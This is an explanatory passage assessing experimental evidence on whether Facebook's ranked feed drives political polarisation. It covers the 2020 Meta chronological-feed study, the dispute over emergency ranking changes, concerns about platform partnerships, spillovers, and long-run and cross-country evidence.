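The disagreement centres on an experiment that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* It was part of the same partnership between academics and Meta as the experiment that cut like-minded posts. Iyer (2023) describes the design in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In August 2020 the team recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds, randomly assigned them to the ranked feed or a chronological one, and invited them to complete five surveys. The treatment lasted from 24 September to 23 December, through the presidential election and the dispute over its result. The researchers predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation, political knowledge and political participation.

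People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and reacted to fewer posts. Some of that time went to other apps, with use of TikTok rising by 36% and YouTube by 20%. What people saw on Facebook also changed:

| Share of Facebook content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
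| From all other sources (the remainder) | 25.6% | 33.2% |

People given the chronological feed saw a share of content from untrustworthy sources that was more than two thirds higher, and almost half as much uncivil content. But the researchers detected no change in affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

The experiment is a weaker test of the filter bubble than it seems. Ranking increased the share of posts from both sides, so Facebook users saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every opposing one with either feed. The experiment therefore cannot show what would happen if that ratio changed. It is better evidence about the combined effect of ranking, though some of the changes may have offset each other. For example, less incivility might have calmed people while more untrustworthy content angered them.

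Guess and colleagues wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects" on polarisation in individuals, as quoted in the magazine Reason (2023). In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, estimates that this experiment and two related ones changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has a standard deviation of 25 degrees, that is a change of less than 0.75 degrees.

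The result therefore makes it unlikely that leaving Facebook's ranked feed during the 2020 campaign quickly made the average user much less hostile to the other party. It doesn't rule out an effect that is smaller, takes years to appear, or occurs whichever feed people use.

The volunteers were also a small minority. A related experiment removed reshared posts and also had no detectable effect on polarisation. In that experiment, 193,880 people agreed to take part, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers weighted both experiments to represent users in general, but weighting corrects only for traits they measured.

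### Was this Facebook's usual ranking?

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had changed its ranking during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the ranked feed that served as the control, but Guess and colleagues did not report them.

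Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the changes using another Meta dataset, which records how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than before. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

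A rough calculation shows how much of that difference the emergency changes might explain. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59.1. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, it would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, without them. Facebook's usual ranking would then have reduced untrustworthy content by 22% instead of 41%. This probably overstates the role of the changes, because the drop began on 3 November and covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and the dates when most of the 63 changes took effect are not public.

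Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They agreed that readers should not apply the results to other versions of the ranking, but stood by their overall conclusions. Their article had already warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. *Science*, which published the experiment, decided that it needed no correction, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

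The objection seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It bears less directly on polarisation, because Bagchi and colleagues measured what news people viewed, not their attitudes. But if the emergency measures also made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild ranking, and could have missed an effect of the usual ranking.

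### Research in partnership with a platform

Some critics object to the partnership between Meta and the academics. Meta paid for the research and handled the data on individual users, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, and twelve of the experiment's authors came from the company. But the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject them only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The academic lead authors had final control over the articles' content.

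Wagner called the studies rigorous and transparent but still concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". A company can influence research without changing the results, for instance by deciding what data to collect and what research is practical.

The researchers' main safeguard was pre-registration, which means recording the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the results. Readers could compare the article with the plan and notice if Meta or the academics had dropped an embarrassing outcome or switched to a more flattering test. Pre-registration therefore guards well against someone adjusting the analysis to get a null result, but it doesn't address who chose the questions.

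Pre-registration also doesn't bind the platform. Bagchi and colleagues point out that companies do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew what researchers would measure could improve its feed only for the duration of the study. They present no evidence that Meta did this, and the emergency measures had an obvious purpose unrelated to the study.

Gauthier and colleagues avoided the partnership problem by studying X without the company's involvement. However, their sample was smaller, and they had to rely mostly on people's own reports of which feed they used. They also acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during the study without their knowledge. Researchers who work independently avoid the company's influence over their research, but they still need platforms to disclose changes. Just Security, a law and policy journal, drew a similar lesson from the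 Meta studies and argued for government transparency mandates.

Meta and its academic partners also disagreed about what the results meant. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* as further evidence that Meta's main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who led the project, disputed the company's interpretation in private, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

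### Effects that reach both groups

Even a fully independent experiment measures only the difference between a treatment group and a control group. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that much of social media's effect on a society would not appear in that difference. They use a power grid as an analogy. If engineers overload a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and the lights stay on. If they overload enough of them, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. In both cases, anyone comparing the overloaded substations with the others would find no difference and wrongly conclude that heavy demand doesn't cause blackouts.

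Social networks connect people in a similar way. If Maria gets a chronological Facebook feed, she still sees posts that friends found through their ranked feeds and shared, and she may hear about others over dinner. People in Twitter's own experiment also saw posts shared this way. Guess and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. To avoid it, researchers would have to assign whole circles of friends and relatives to the same feed, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no experiment that had done so.

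Researchers can also simulate a change that applies to everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models giving all users a chronological feed. It predicts an average of 1.5 fewer retweets per user, though engagement rises in about a third of the months modelled. In the simulation, users also spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already retweeted. The model predicts engagement, not attitudes, so it doesn't show whether such a society would be less polarised.

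Politicians and publishers can also spread the effects of ranking to people who never see a ranked feed. If angry posts reach more people, a senator who wants attention has a reason to write more of them, and newspapers and television may then report what the senator wrote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research by Frimer and colleagues, who measured a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to positive feedback on uncivil tweets. An experiment on individual feeds would miss most of this change, because both groups in it have the same politicians. But politicians would get likes and reposts on a chronological feed too, so the finding does not show how much ranking contributed.

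### Late removal and slow change

Switching off an algorithm may not undo what it has already done. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app. Long-time users who stopped for a week would forget very little, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result on X to people continuing to follow accounts the algorithm introduced to them. They think this could also explain the null result on Facebook, but they tested it only on X, and say that other platforms need an experiment in which people switch an algorithm on.

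Leaving a platform removes those accounts as well, and experiments that test this have had mixed results. Facebook users who stayed away for a month before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarised. In 2020, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and randomly chose some to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook shifted self-reported votes away from Donald Trump by 2.6%, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. A shift that size could decide a close election, but the result was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested. Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on both experiments, told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that people may hear so much about politics in a presidential year that social media adds little.

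Small effects could also build up over time. Cunningham reports that affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over forty years, or about 0.03 a year. The Meta experiments, which Cunningham counts as a month and a half of treatment, could therefore have missed an effect as large as an average year's growth. If 0.03 were added every month and a half and never faded, the total would pass 1.1 in less than five years. Nobody has shown that effects accumulate like this, and they may well fade as people get used to a feed. The experiment that inserted news into feeds for six months found a change of only 0.044.

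Some attitudes also change more slowly than others. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers on the Facebook and Instagram experiment, described the attitudes they studied as very slow to change. Views on current events, which shifted on X while party feeling did not, may change faster. If Democrats and Republicans both moved to the right by the same amount, the shift would not show up in a measure of polarisation, because they would still be equally far apart. However, Piccardi and colleagues changed party feeling within about a week.

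### How an experiment could miss a shift in everyone

This example uses invented numbers to show how these limits could combine. The first column is for a country where nobody has ever had a ranked feed. The other two are for groups in an experiment in a country where everyone has used ranked feeds for ten years. Each figure is the average gap, in degrees, between people's ratings of their own party and the other party.

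| | No ranked feeds, ever | Control group (ranked feed) | Treatment group (chronological feed for three months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap due to causes other than ranking | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Added by politicians and media that adapted to ranking | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Added by friends with ranked feeds | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Left over from years of using a ranked feed | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Added by the person's present ranked feed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
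| Total | 40 | 50 | 49.5 |

Ranking has widened the gap by 10 degrees, but the experiment shows a difference of only 0.5 degrees. With a standard deviation of 25 degrees, that is 0.02 standard deviations, below Cunningham's limit of 0.03. The researchers cannot observe the first column.

The experiment would give the same result if ranking had added only the last half degree, and television and party politics had produced the other 49.5. The example therefore shows only that ranking could have a large effect on society even when the experiment finds a small difference between groups.

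Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media is 10 to 20 times as large as the effects such experiments measure. Multiplying the upper limit of 0.03 standard deviations by these factors gives 0.3 to 0.6, or between a quarter and just over half of the growth in American polarisation. Cunningham also writes that the experiments are consistent with social media having caused all of that growth, but that would require a factor of about 37. The factors are rough judgements, and the true effect on individuals could be much smaller than the upper limit, which would make the total smaller too.

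### Polarisation before the feeds and beyond them

The main evidence against a large role for personalised feeds is that American polarisation was rising well before they existed. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, note that 71% of voters chose the same party for president and the House of Representatives in 1972, and 90% did in 2012. Most of that rise came before Google personalised search for everyone or Twitter ranked its timeline. Personalisation therefore can't have started the trend, although it could have prolonged it or sped it up.

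Boxell and colleagues also compared age groups, using a long-running national survey. They combined nine measures of polarisation into an index, including affective polarisation, voting for a single party and how closely people's views on different issues align.

| | Aged 18–39 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Used social media in 2012 | 80% | Under 20% |
| Saw information online about the 2012 campaign | 60% | 26% |
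| Rise in the polarisation index, 1996 to 2012 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Polarisation grew more than seven times as much among the oldest as among the young. It should have grown faster among the young if the internet had been the main cause and had affected only the people who used it. The journal version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), used eight measures and found the same pattern comparing people over 65 with those under 40. Brown University (2017) reports that this version extended the data to 2016.

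Spillovers also complicate this argument, because young people who became polarised online may have influenced their grandparents, or pushed politicians and television channels towards more extreme positions. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that such indirect effects would have to be very large relative to the direct effect. Spillovers that reached everyone equally would not be enough, because young people would still experience the direct effect as well. Older people would also have to be more easily influenced, or have another source of polarisation. Cable television and talk radio, which Cunningham mentions as channels for partisan argument, are obvious candidates for that other source.

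The age comparison is therefore strong evidence against the internet as the main cause of polarisation up to 2016, but much weaker evidence about personalised feeds today. The survey recorded whether people used the internet, not whether software selected what they saw, and the data end in the year Twitter introduced ranking. The people in each age group also changed over time. Someone aged 75 in 2012 was 59 in 1996, so part of the increase among the oldest may come from one generation replacing another.

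Comparisons between countries also suggest that platforms alone are not enough to polarise a society. Cunningham points out that affective polarisation has not risen in other countries as it has in the United States, although people elsewhere use many of the same platforms. Platforms could still polarise a society in combination with something more particular to the United States, such as its two-party system.

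Some evidence from whole populations points the other way. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that heavier use of digital media mostly went with more polarisation, though this varied between countries. The causal studies it covered also found that social media and internet use increased polarisation in established democracies. In some of these studies, researchers compare places that got internet access earlier with places that got it later, for reasons they assume were unrelated to politics. This lets them capture slow effects and spillovers between neighbours that an experiment on individuals would miss.

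But a place that gets the internet gets news sites, discussion groups and campaign advertising along with personalised feeds, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of personalisation. To isolate it, a platform would have to give whole communities different feeds for a year or more and disclose every other change it made to the ranking. Even then, the comparison would miss the effects of politicians and national media adapting to the feeds most people had, because those effects would reach all the communities.
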